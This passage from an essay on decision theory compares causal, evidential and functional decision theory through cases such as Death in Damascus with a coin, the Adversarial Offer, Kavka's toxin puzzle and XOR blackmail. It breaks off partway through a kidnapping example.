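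In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal and a related one by Wallace calculate expected utility incorrectly in many of these cases. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's version. Paul's case shows one reason to distrust mixed decisions. If only a psychopath would accept even an 8.6% risk of pressing, then deciding to take that risk is already evidence that Paul is a psychopath. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT, and describes how cases like Egan's led philosophers to modify or reject it, though many had thought it more successful than EDT.

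### A coin that Death can't foresee

In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the story of Death. The merchant sells the agent the use of a coin. If it lands heads, she goes to Aleppo, and if it lands tails, she stays in Damascus. Death can foresee whether she will use the coin, but not how it will land, so using it gives her a 50% chance of avoiding him.

Suppose the merchant charges 1. Under CDT, staying is worth 1,000 − 1,000d and fleeing is worth 1,000d − 1. These add up to 999 whatever d is, so the better option is always worth at least 499.5. A fair coin is worth the average of the two, 499.5, minus the merchant's fee, which leaves 498.5. Lu gives a similar proof and agrees with Ahmed that CDT never recommends paying for the coin.

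| | Value by CDT's calculation, at equilibrium | What she expects once she knows her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 499.5 | 0 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 499.5 | −1 |
| Pay for the coin | 498.5 | 498.5 |

The CDT agent refuses to pay $1 for a coin that Death can't foresee, and so gives up an even chance of a long life. EDT and FDT agents pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call her refusal "wildly irrational". They point out that choosing at random doesn't help if Death can foresee the result, although CDT values such a choice as highly as a coin he can't foresee.

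Lu defends CDT by arguing that once someone explains how Death can foresee everything about the agent except the coin, it is no longer clear that she should want the coin. This objection has some force, because Yudkowsky and Soares place Death in a deterministic world, where no coin could be truly random. But the story is easy to repair. Death might know the agent's character well enough to foresee any choice that depends on it, and still be unable to foresee when an atom will decay. Lu also suggests that defenders of CDT can accept its odd advice. Death is already committed to one city, and if the agent thinks each is about equally likely, a coin can't improve her chances in either. But she knows that if she chooses without the coin, she will choose the city where Death is.

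Benjamin Levinstein and Soares use problems like this one to argue for FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They note that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and hope these cases will be less controversial. A defender of CDT might still reply that nobody will ever meet Death and be offered a coin. A case where an ordinary swindler could make money from CDT agents would be harder to dismiss.

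### Two boxes for a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a predictor in a problem called the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he predicted she wouldn't buy. Both believe his prediction is 75% likely to be right, and she has no source of randomness that he can't predict.

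Whichever box she buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average it holds $0.75 and she loses $0.25. EDT and FDT agents therefore don't buy a box.

A CDT agent reasons differently, because her purchase can't change what is in the boxes:

1. Let p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller predicted she would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ her credence that he predicted she would buy neither. These add up to 1.
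2. The first box contains $3 unless he predicted that she would buy it, so her credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box, it is p₀ + p₁.
3. These two credences add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of them must therefore be 1/2 or more.
4. By her calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50. It costs $1, so buying it gains her at least $0.50.

She buys the box. As soon as she has paid for it, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

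None of her options is ratifiable. If the seller's mistakes are evenly divided between the two wrong predictions, CDT values her options as follows:

| She is sure that she will | Buy the first box | Buy the second box | Buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| Buy the second box | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy neither | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

In each row, some other option looks better than the one she is sure she will take. Even if she decides to keep her money, she will think both boxes are probably full and wish she had bought one.

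The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%. If he is right 60% of the time instead of 75%, he can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent values one of them at $1.125 or more and buys it, but it contains $0.90 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people are predictable enough for this, and mention an online rock-paper-scissors program. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

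### Paying to avoid the offer

The CDT agent loses money only on average, and the two sides disagree about which average matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that produces a guaranteed loss. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he tells the buyer he will cancel the offer if she pays him $0.20. She can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

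She could avoid any loss by refusing to pay on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday. But a CDT agent knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday, and she treats that choice as an event she can foresee but not control. She expects the box she buys to contain $0.75 on average, which would leave her with a loss of $0.25, so she pays $0.20 to avoid it. Philosophers call a set of deals a Dutch book if it guarantees a loss.

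An EDT agent would also pay the $0.20 on Monday if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday, because she would want to avoid Tuesday's purchase. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a simpler scheme, in which the seller lets the buyer return the box for a small fee. It may fail, because a CDT agent who expects to return the box might not buy it.

A defender of CDT can point out that agents often disagree with their earlier selves for good reason. A CDT agent would pay to commit herself to one box before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction, because the commitment could affect what the predictor puts in the box and her later choice can't. An EDT agent has a similar reason to change her mind when the boxes are transparent, because she has seen what they contain. Oesterheld and Conitzer find no such reason here, since the seller has already made his prediction by Monday and nothing relevant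 happens between the two decisions. The buyer's judgment of Tuesday's purchase changes only because the purchase has become her present choice.

In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed describes a CDT agent who turns down free money for the same reason. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, whichever one a brain scan indicated she would not end up taking. She can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose in five minutes. If she waits, she expects to find her box empty and have only the $1,000. If she chooses now, by CDT's calculation, one of the boxes is worth at least $500,000. She therefore refuses the $1,000, takes a box and finds it empty. Her box would also have been empty if she had waited, but she would have had the $1,000.

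### What the buyer gets wrong

The seller doesn't lie to the buyer. The buyer knows the seller's rule and track record, and that any box she buys is probably empty. She may still be mistaken about what she will do, depending on how far she has followed her own reasoning.

Suppose she is leaning towards the first box and expects the seller to have noticed. She concludes that the second box is probably full, and buys it. Until then, she thought she would buy the first box, so she acted on a belief about herself that her act made false. A seller who followed her reasoning one step further would have predicted the second box and left it empty. A predictor can therefore profit from someone who believes the opposite of what she is about to do. He doesn't have to give her that belief, and she loses it as soon as she decides.

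A buyer who keeps revising her credences doesn't make this mistake. She knows that she is undecided and that both boxes look equally good. If she then buys one, she acts against her true belief that a box she buys is 75% likely to be empty. Under CDT, she should set that belief aside because buying the box wouldn't make it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent who meets Death in the same way. She knows that she will die wherever she goes, but when she compares the cities, she imagines moving herself while leaving Death where he is.

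A bookmaker can make money from the difference between these two ways of thinking, and *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a general method. The agent places a bet in the same act as her decision, so CDT has her value it by what that act would cause. Then, before she has seen anything new, the bookmaker offers her another bet on the same outcome, which she values by what she now expects. In Damascus, he could offer her a ticket that pays $10 if she survives. If she stays and buys it in one act, she values it at about $5, because she treats Death as about equally likely to be in either city. Once she has decided to stay, she knows that Death will be there too, so she would sell the ticket back for a cent and lose nearly $5 without having been misinformed about anything.

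### Can she make herself unpredictable?

If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't foresee, she has at least a 50% chance of buying a full box, and she gains $0.50 or more on average. Defenders of CDT might conclude that the scheme works only on people who forget to toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer give several reasons to doubt this:

- CDT never strictly prefers the coin. It allows the agent to toss one if she is indifferent between the boxes, but she could also follow CDT by always taking the first in alphabetical order, and the seller could learn that habit.
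- The seller can put an extra cent in one of the boxes, and she may no longer be indifferent.
- If he can see her toss a coin, he can announce that he will empty both boxes when she does. Tossing it would then *cause* her to lose, so CDT tells her not to. She buys a box without it and loses $0.25 on average.

The seller could instead leave both boxes empty whenever he predicts that she will toss a coin. This makes randomising unratifiable as well, because if she decided to toss a coin, she would be sure that both boxes were empty and prefer to buy neither. But it may also protect her from the original scheme. If she thinks he probably expected her to toss a coin, she thinks both boxes are probably empty, so under CDT she should keep her money.

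This works only if the seller responds to the odds she adopts. If he could only simulate her choice a fixed number of times, with the coin landing independently in each simulation, his response would change continuously as she changed the odds. Some mixture of acts would then be ratifiable, by a fixed-point theorem like the one for elections. He can remove every ratifiable option only by treating an agent who certainly buys the first box differently from one who almost certainly does. Some people consider this test unfair because it penalises how she chooses as well as what she chooses. Others reply that the odds are part of what she does, and that people can sometimes tell when someone is choosing at random.

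The buyer may also have no way to be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that she is a deterministic computer program and that the seller has her source code, so he can run it and see which box she buys. Anyone who defends CDT by saying that its agents are always unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the question of whether the Adversarial Offer could arise. It notes that the buyer regrets each of her three options as soon as she chooses it, and leaves open whether one of its arguments could be extended to show that such problems are unrealizable. That is hard to believe for human buyers, because the seller needs only a small advantage and people are seldom perfectly unpredictable.

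### Requiring a stable choice

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a CDT buyer should take a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer have her evaluate the boxes using her credences from before she deliberated. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an act must have the highest expected utility at the moment she chooses it. On this version, she can't rationally choose either box, because choosing one would make the other look better. She can't rationally choose to keep her money either. She should remain undecided, and if the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. She then has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

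If he *can* foresee how it will end, the problem has no equilibrium, because no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but also understands the view that the rules of rationality neither require nor forbid any option here. In that case, paying $0.20 might be sensible for someone who knows she is inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday.

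This is a good answer to the claim that CDT *recommends* a losing purchase. But a decision theory that makes no recommendation gives the buyer no reason to keep her money, and a seller with her source code will know what she does in that case. EDT and FDT both give her a reason to refuse.

Other repairs leave CDT able to give advice in more cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider policy-CDT, in which the agent follows the plan that CDT would have recommended committing to before her first decision. On Monday, planning to refuse both offers is better than paying $0.20, so she pays nothing. But if the seller offers the boxes without an earlier choice, policy-CDT recommends the same choice as CDT, and she loses $0.25 on average.

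Policy-CDT can also make trivial decisions important. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, CDT would have had her commit to taking one box, because the commitment would affect the scan. Under policy-CDT, she therefore takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes. Policy-CDT's recommendation is also unclear if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision for him and they share a bank account. If they both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20.

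A more promising repair gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one. In one set, the first box is probably empty, and in another, the second is. She judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box then has an expected loss of $0.25, and keeping her money is worth $0, so she buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set. But some philosophers think that when one of two bets must win, as one of these boxes must be full, a rational agent should always be willing to take at least one of them at a good price. The buyer violates this principle by refusing both boxes, though refusing them protects her from losing money.

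### A rule against immediate regret

Every option in the Adversarial Offer leads to regret, so the buyer can't choose simply by following a rule against regret. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, starts with the plausible rule that it is irrational to make a decision if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret it. This gives an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because someone who decides to take only the opaque box has reason to regret leaving the visible $1,000 behind, while someone who takes both has nothing to regret.

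Pruss then describes a case without science fiction. A friend puts $1,000 in one of two boxes, choosing the one he thinks you won't take. You may take either box but not both. He only has to guess right more than half the time, whichever box you take. As soon as you decide on one box, you have reason to think the money is in the other. The rule therefore implies that you will be irrational whatever you do, just because your friend knows you fairly well. Pruss isn't sure whether such dilemmas exist or the rule is false, but he leans towards thinking the rule is false.

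He suggests a weaker rule, that learning you have *rationally* made a decision never immediately makes regret rationally required. If taking either of the friend's boxes is neither rational nor irrational, the case doesn't violate this rule. But the weaker rule no longer supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it shows only that taking just one box isn't rational.

An alternative rule would forbid a decision you will regret, but only when you have another option that you wouldn't regret. That rule would still favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it would allow any choice in Damascus or with the friend's boxes. It would also allow the buyer to waste her dollar on an Adversarial Offer, since she would regret keeping the dollar too.

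These rules all rely on a causal idea of regret, in which you compare what you got with what you would have got if you had acted differently while the predictor did the same thing. An FDT agent who stays in Damascus doesn't wish she had fled, because she thinks that if she had been going to flee, Death would have been waiting in Aleppo. Similarly, an FDT buyer who keeps her money can agree that both boxes are probably full and still not regret her choice, because if she had been going to buy one, it would probably have been empty.

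### Whether the loss counts against CDT

A defender of CDT can object to measuring an agent's success by how much people who choose as she does usually get. Schwarz makes this objection about Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers usually have different amounts of money available to them, so comparing their winnings doesn't show who chose better given what was available.

By that standard, the person who refuses the Adversarial Offer makes a costly mistake. If the seller predicted her correctly, both boxes are full, and she passes up a $2 profit. But she keeps all her money, while the CDT agent usually loses a dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer emphasise this difference from Newcomb's problem, where even a CDT agent gains money. The buyer can avoid any loss by refusing, and a seller has a motive to look for people who won't refuse. Some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected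 utility, which CDT assumes, are also Dutch book arguments, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, so it would be odd to accept those and ignore this one.

Schwarz takes more seriously a case of Gallow's in which CDT's advice is perfectly stable. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, going from A to B, from B to C or from C to A. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with. It put $0 in that box, $100 in the one after it and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose that she has taken A:

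| | It predicted that she would keep A | It predicted that she would swap A for B |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps A | $0 | −$100 |
| She swaps A for B | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both columns, so under CDT she should swap. Swapping is also ratifiable, because if she is sure that she will swap, she expects A to contain a debt of $100 and prefers to pay $60 to exchange it for an empty box. The same reasoning applies if she starts with B or C. If the predictor is infallible, she always loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and loses nothing. The CDT agent could also have avoided the fee by taking B at the start.

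Tossing a coin or deliberating more about the swap would not change CDT's advice at that point, because swapping is better whatever the predictor did. The agent is right about what she will do and that her current box probably contains a debt. Schwarz replies that the predictor has treated the two kinds of agent differently, as in Newcomb's problem. It puts a debt in A when it predicts that a CDT agent will take A, but leaves A empty when it predicts that an EDT agent will take it. The reply is consistent, but it implies that a rational agent with true beliefs may pay $60 for a box she could have had for nothing.

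## A reward for intending what one will later have no reason to do

An agent can also lose money because she knows herself too well. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but cause no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink it the following afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts will detect whether she has this intention. The money would be in her account by ten in the morning, and she could keep it even if she then changed her mind about drinking the toxin.

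She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. At first she hopes to get the money without the illness, by intending at midnight to drink and changing her mind in the morning. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink, and at most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend to.

Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. In the afternoon, her choice looks like this:

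| | He has paid her | He hasn't paid her |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| She doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

As in Newcomb's problem, one act is better in both columns. She can foresee this the night before:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, he will either have paid me or not.
2. Drinking won't change that, and it will make me ill.
3. I will therefore have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
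4. I will act on my reasons, so I won't drink.
5. I can't sincerely intend to do something that I'm sure I won't do.

The billionaire is in effect offering to pay the agent for believing that she will do something she won't do. Bob's confidence helped him jump across the chasm. Believing that she will drink doesn't help this agent in the same way, because by the afternoon she gains nothing by drinking.

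Someone who doesn't look ahead can win the $1,000,000 prize. At midnight she assumes that she will drink the toxin. The next afternoon she notices that she keeps the money whether or not she drinks, so she pours the toxin away. At midnight, then, she believed the opposite of what she was going to do.

### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. In his view, people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, as evidence limits what they can believe. The reward gives the agent a reason to *intend* to drink, but she has no reason to *drink*. If intentions were instead commands that people give themselves, she could give the command at midnight.

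The contract bars her from getting around this by hiring a hypnotist, making herself forget the facts, or giving herself an outside incentive, such as paying a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* defines a rational constraint on intention as one that stops an agent from forming the intention rationally, though she might still acquire it under hypnosis. Kavka's argument supports at least this kind of constraint.

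*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) considers whether she could win by making a resolute promise to herself, which the contract doesn't forbid. Kavka thinks this would work only for the rare person who takes pride in never releasing herself from such a promise. *On the Rationalist* also denies that an intention amounts to a promise to oneself that one must keep. If she can release herself without losing anything, the promise gives her no reason to drink.

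### Gauthier's case for drinking

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that drinking the toxin is rational. He judges a way of deliberating by all its effects on the agent's life, including the options it opens up. An agent who judges each act only by what will follow from it can't form the intention to drink and gets nothing, while one who keeps worthwhile commitments can form it and ends up with $990,000 after allowing for the illness. Gauthier concludes that the second way of deliberating is rational, and that drinking is rational because it results from deliberating that way.

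He doesn't think she should keep every commitment. His test is whether she expects keeping it to leave her at least as well off as if she had never made one:

- She promises to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that she has to prepare for an important interview. She would have been better off making no promise, so she may break it.
- She offers $100 for something that is worth more than that to her, though the seller would have taken $50. She is still better off than if she had made no offer, so she should pay.
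- She forms the intention to drink the toxin. Drinking leaves her with $990,000 instead of nothing, so she should drink.

Threats usually fail this test. Suppose she threatens to stop maintaining a lane she shares with a neighbour unless he keeps doing his part, and he stops anyway. If she carries out the threat, she loses the use of the lane and is worse off than if she had never made it. Carrying it out would therefore be irrational, and if she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier admits this is somewhat embarrassing, because he had previously defended the rationality of deterrence.

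Gauthier's critics can agree that she would benefit from being someone who drinks. They see this as a useful kind of irrationality that it might be rational to acquire. Gauthier notes that they could recommend the same way of deliberating that he does and still deny that it is rational. He concedes that their position is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating. *On the Rationalist* answers that he hasn't ruled out "rational irrationality". This is a fair objection, since being rational might sometimes leave an agent worse off.

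Gauthier also considers a case in which the agent could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, winning the million would be worth a miserable night. Gauthier thinks she would do better still to decide to drink the toxin and then sleep comfortably. But if she only decided to drink it, she could still change her mind in the morning, which the straps would prevent.

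### Bratman's middle view

Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) gives two reasons why people need plans. They don't have time to keep reconsidering everything, and they can coordinate their activities only if they can predict what they will do. An agent who dropped a plan whenever something else looked better would lose these benefits. But Bratman thinks she shouldn't form an intention if she already thinks it would be rational to abandon it when the time comes.

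Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) describes the condition that Bratman adds to separate plans worth keeping from plans like drinking the toxin. Once the plan is over, the agent must be glad if she kept to it and regret it if she didn't. Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) gives the example of someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that she will want more then, but that she would later regret having more. She can therefore rationally resist the temptation, despite what she wants at the time.

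The plan to drink the toxin fails this test because, with the money already in her account, she would regret having drunk it and be glad if she hadn't. If the billionaire paid her for drinking rather than for intending to drink, she would be glad she drank and could easily form the intention. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka about the toxin but, like Gauthier, allows a plan to outweigh a passing preference.

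Regret is not always a reliable guide to whether a commitment is rational. Holton describes a man called Yuri who is in love with both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. It would clearly be rational for him to commit to one of them. But he might be content with either choice or regret both, and he fails to meet Bratman's condition in both cases.

### With and without a means of binding oneself

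A CDT agent doesn't drink, because drinking can't cause the payment. An EDT agent doesn't either, because she has already seen her bank balance and would learn nothing new about it by drinking. If they foresee this, neither can form the intention to drink, so neither receives the payment.

Both would bind themselves if the billionaire allowed it. Suppose the agent can sign a contract before midnight to forfeit $50,000 unless she drinks. The next afternoon, drinking costs her $10,000 and refusing costs her $50,000, so she drinks. Because she knows this in advance, at midnight she can sincerely intend to drink, and she ends up with $990,000. Her belief that she will drink is true because the contract has given her a reason to do it.

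An FDT agent doesn't need the contract if her intention at midnight depends on correctly working out what she will do in the afternoon. In that case, her decision procedure settles both what she intends and what she does. Suppose that the scanner is right 99% of the time:

- Drinking: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $980,000
- Not drinking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

She drinks the toxin even after seeing the money in her account, for the same reason that she would pay the driver who rescued her from the desert. At midnight, she already knew that she would drink it. If a hypnotist could give her the intention without affecting her afternoon decision, she would have no reason to drink, so she would take the million and pour the toxin away.

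In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's earlier work. One difference is that for Gauthier, the agent has a reason to drink because she has made a commitment, while in FDT she has one because her decision is linked to the scanner's reading.

### Pills that change what an agent wants

The agent could also win the prize by taking a pill that made her want the toxin, if the contract allowed it. Suppose that after taking it, she would value drinking the toxin at $5,000, even after accounting for the illness. She could then intend to drink it, expect to drink it and do so. The pill gains her $990,000 by her original preferences and $1,005,000 by her new ones, so she should take it whichever she uses to judge it.

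The answer is less clear if the pill works permanently and she goes on to drink the toxin every day. By her original preferences, each day of illness is as bad as losing $10,000, so 100 days would cancel out the prize. By her new preferences, each day is as good as gaining $5,000. If the pill were judged by her new preferences, taking it could be justified no matter what it made her value. It therefore seems better to judge it by the preferences she has when she decides whether to take it. These may include a wish to be happy later, whatever she then enjoys.

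*What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (Hinchman 2016) supports this answer with an example. Someone is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. He plans to spend a week with his parents first, to show how much he loves them. He knows he will later regret the visit, but this is no reason to cancel it. Hinchman uses the case to argue against Bratman's condition, which would wrongly treat the visit like drinking the toxin.

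Hinchman allows that people may sensibly plan for how they will change. A couple who think that only sell-outs live in suburbs, for example, may plan for the different view they will have as parents. On Hinchman's account, an agent who forms an intention must be able to imagine looking back without regretting that she trusted it. She imagines this from a point of view that makes sense to her now, which may differ from the one she will actually have.

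In a case that Derek Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He says he loves his children, but he tells the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out.

The man's preferences before he takes the drug and after it wears off both support taking it. What he wants while drugged doesn't affect whether he was right to take it. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The drug may save the children, but inviting someone to kill them is still irrational. Gauthier's critics similarly say that it may be rational to become someone who would drink the toxin but still irrational to drink it.

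A predictor that wanted the agent to be wrong about her next act could give her a pill that made her want to drink the toxin but wore off at noon. At midnight she would expect to drink it, but in the afternoon she would pour it away. This would work only if she didn't know when the pill would wear off.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent who expects to abandon her plan can respond in two ways. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's solutions to the toxin puzzle.

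Gauthier's story of two farmers shows the difference. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. He will help her only if he believes she will help him in return, and he can tell whether she is sincere. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she will gain nothing by helping him once he has helped her.

Suppose her crops are worth $6,000 to her if she harvests them alone and $10,000 if he helps. Helping him costs her $2,000, and a lawyer would charge her $1,000 for a contract that forces her to help.

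| How she chooses | What happens | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, without a contract | She knows she wouldn't help him, so he doesn't help her | $6,000 |
| Sophisticated, with a contract | They help each other | $7,000 |
| Resolute | They help each other | $8,000 |
| Naive | She sincerely expects to help him, but doesn't | $10,000 |

The resolute farmer saves the lawyer's fee. The naive farmer does best because she is wrong about what she will do, but nobody can adopt naivety as a strategy. A farmer who planned to be naive would know that she wasn't going to help, and her neighbour would notice.

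Holton objects that this strong form of resolution gives too little weight to the agent's later choice, as if she were a machine locked into a plan. The resolute farmer can answer that she is still free to refuse and chooses to help because helping is part of a plan that benefits her. This answer is more convincing if, like Gauthier, she is willing to drop a plan that turns out to be foolish.

Choosing between whole plans doesn't always work better than predicting one's later choice. In an example from Schwarz, an agent can go through the left door to a room with a box containing $7, or through the right door to a room where she can take either a black box or a white one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two boxes she would take and put $10 in it, leaving the other empty.

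Suppose she has no idea which box she would take. If she uses CDT to compare whole plans, she values "go right and take the black box" at $5, because there is a 50% chance that the psychologist filled the black box. She values the white-box plan equally, so going left for $7 looks best. But if she goes right and takes whichever box she is inclined to take, she gets $10. A sophisticated CDT agent sees this and goes right. An FDT agent also goes right, because she treats the psychologist's prediction as depending on her plan.

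### Whether being rewarded makes an act rational

Gibbard and Harper, who introduced *Death in Damascus* to decision theory, concluded from Newcomb's problem that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich but still be irrational. This is plainly true in some cases. If a billionaire paid a million dollars to everyone who always chose the first option in alphabetical order, most people would want to become that sort of person, but they wouldn't conclude that the alphabet is a good guide to what is worth choosing.

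Schwarz makes a similar point against FDT. He grants that selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, partly because they get better opportunities and deter blackmail. But he judges a decision theory by how well its choices turn out across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By that standard, once the money is in the account, pouring the toxin away is $10,000 better than drinking it.

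Yudkowsky and Soares would judge a theory by how well its followers do in fair problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. This excludes a case in which a billionaire rewards people for choosing alphabetically, because he rewards their method rather than their choice. Schwarz objects that this definition favours FDT. A defender of CDT could say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box.

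The toxin puzzle is hard to classify by this definition. The billionaire pays for an intention and doesn't care whether anyone drinks. A naive agent who expects to drink and then doesn't ends up $10,000 better off than the FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude her because she falsely believed at midnight that she would drink, but then they aren't judging agents only by how well they do.

Schwarz also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make people worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent who already exists can avoid the misery by not having them.

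One reader objects that the case is impossible, because each ancestor needs a father who reasoned in the same way, and the first ancestor would have had no reason to have children. This objection works only if every father is certain to have made the same choice as his son. Schwarz answers that he meant the father's choice to strongly indicate the son's, not guarantee it.

Agents may be able to get many of the rewards that FDT promises without giving up CDT, if they care about the right things. Schwarz gives the example of a prisoner and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses because that shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. If she cares equally about both sentences, staying silent cuts the total from ten years to two when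 her clone is silent, and doesn't change it when her clone confesses. She therefore has no reason to confess and may have a good reason not to.

A CDT agent could win Kavka's prize in the same way, if she were one of the rare people who take pride in keeping promises to themselves. If breaking her promise would feel worse to her than losing $10,000, she would drink the toxin, and she would know at midnight that she was going to.

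## A predictor that chooses whom to approach and what to say

A predictor that never lies can still decide whom to write to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 worth of damage to her house. A greedy predictor, known for its honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if it sent her a letter asking for $1,000. In the letter, it says that it has written to her because either her house has termites or she is going to pay, but not both. The predictor is never wrong, and it sends the letter only when this statement is true.

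| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Her house has termites | no letter | letter |
| Her house has no termites | letter | no letter |

Paying does not affect whether there are termites. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. It comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), where the victim is an AI system that trades shares and the bad news is a possible scandal at a company it has invested in.

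If the letter arrives, either the homeowner has termites and will refuse to pay, or she has none and will pay. Her credence that she has termites must therefore equal her credence that she will refuse. An EDT agent pays, because she is certain that she has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, and that she has none and loses only $1,000 if she pays.

If 1% of houses have termites, the average losses are:

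- Someone who pays: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Someone who refuses: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The payer and the refuser have termites equally often. The payer's extra $990 changes only what the letter means. For her, a letter means the house is sound and no letter means termites, while for the refuser it is the other way round. Both can correctly tell from their post whether they have termites. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the chance of a scandal is 0.4%, the scandal would cost $150 million and the letter asks for $100 million. A system that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

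The letter can also mislead the homeowner about what she will do. Suppose she hasn't worked out how she would respond and thinks she is as likely to pay as to refuse. Since 99% of payers get the letter and only 1% of refusers do, she should be 99% confident on reading it that she will pay. If she then thinks it over and refuses, she learns that she has termites, and the letter, though true, will have made her almost sure of the opposite of what she does.

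CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, for different reasons. The CDT agent treats the state of the house as fixed, so paying just costs her $1,000. The FDT agent thinks that her decision affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the termites do. If they refuse and have termites, they also disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent thinks she would still have had the letter and the termites, which would make the infallible predictor wrong, while the FDT agent thinks she would have had the termites without the letter.

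In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail", since this isn't what people normally mean by it. He also points out that people who refuse to pay benefit from a free warning, because the predictor writes to them only when they have termites, perhaps to stay credible with people who do pay.

### Whether the letter counts against EDT

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news" and of commending the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think he chose the wrong case. Lewis relied on Newcomb's problem, where FDT agents also take one box, but not for the sake of good news. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the charge better, and a case of their own, which needs no predictor, better still.

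In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, and it is right 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he now sees red.

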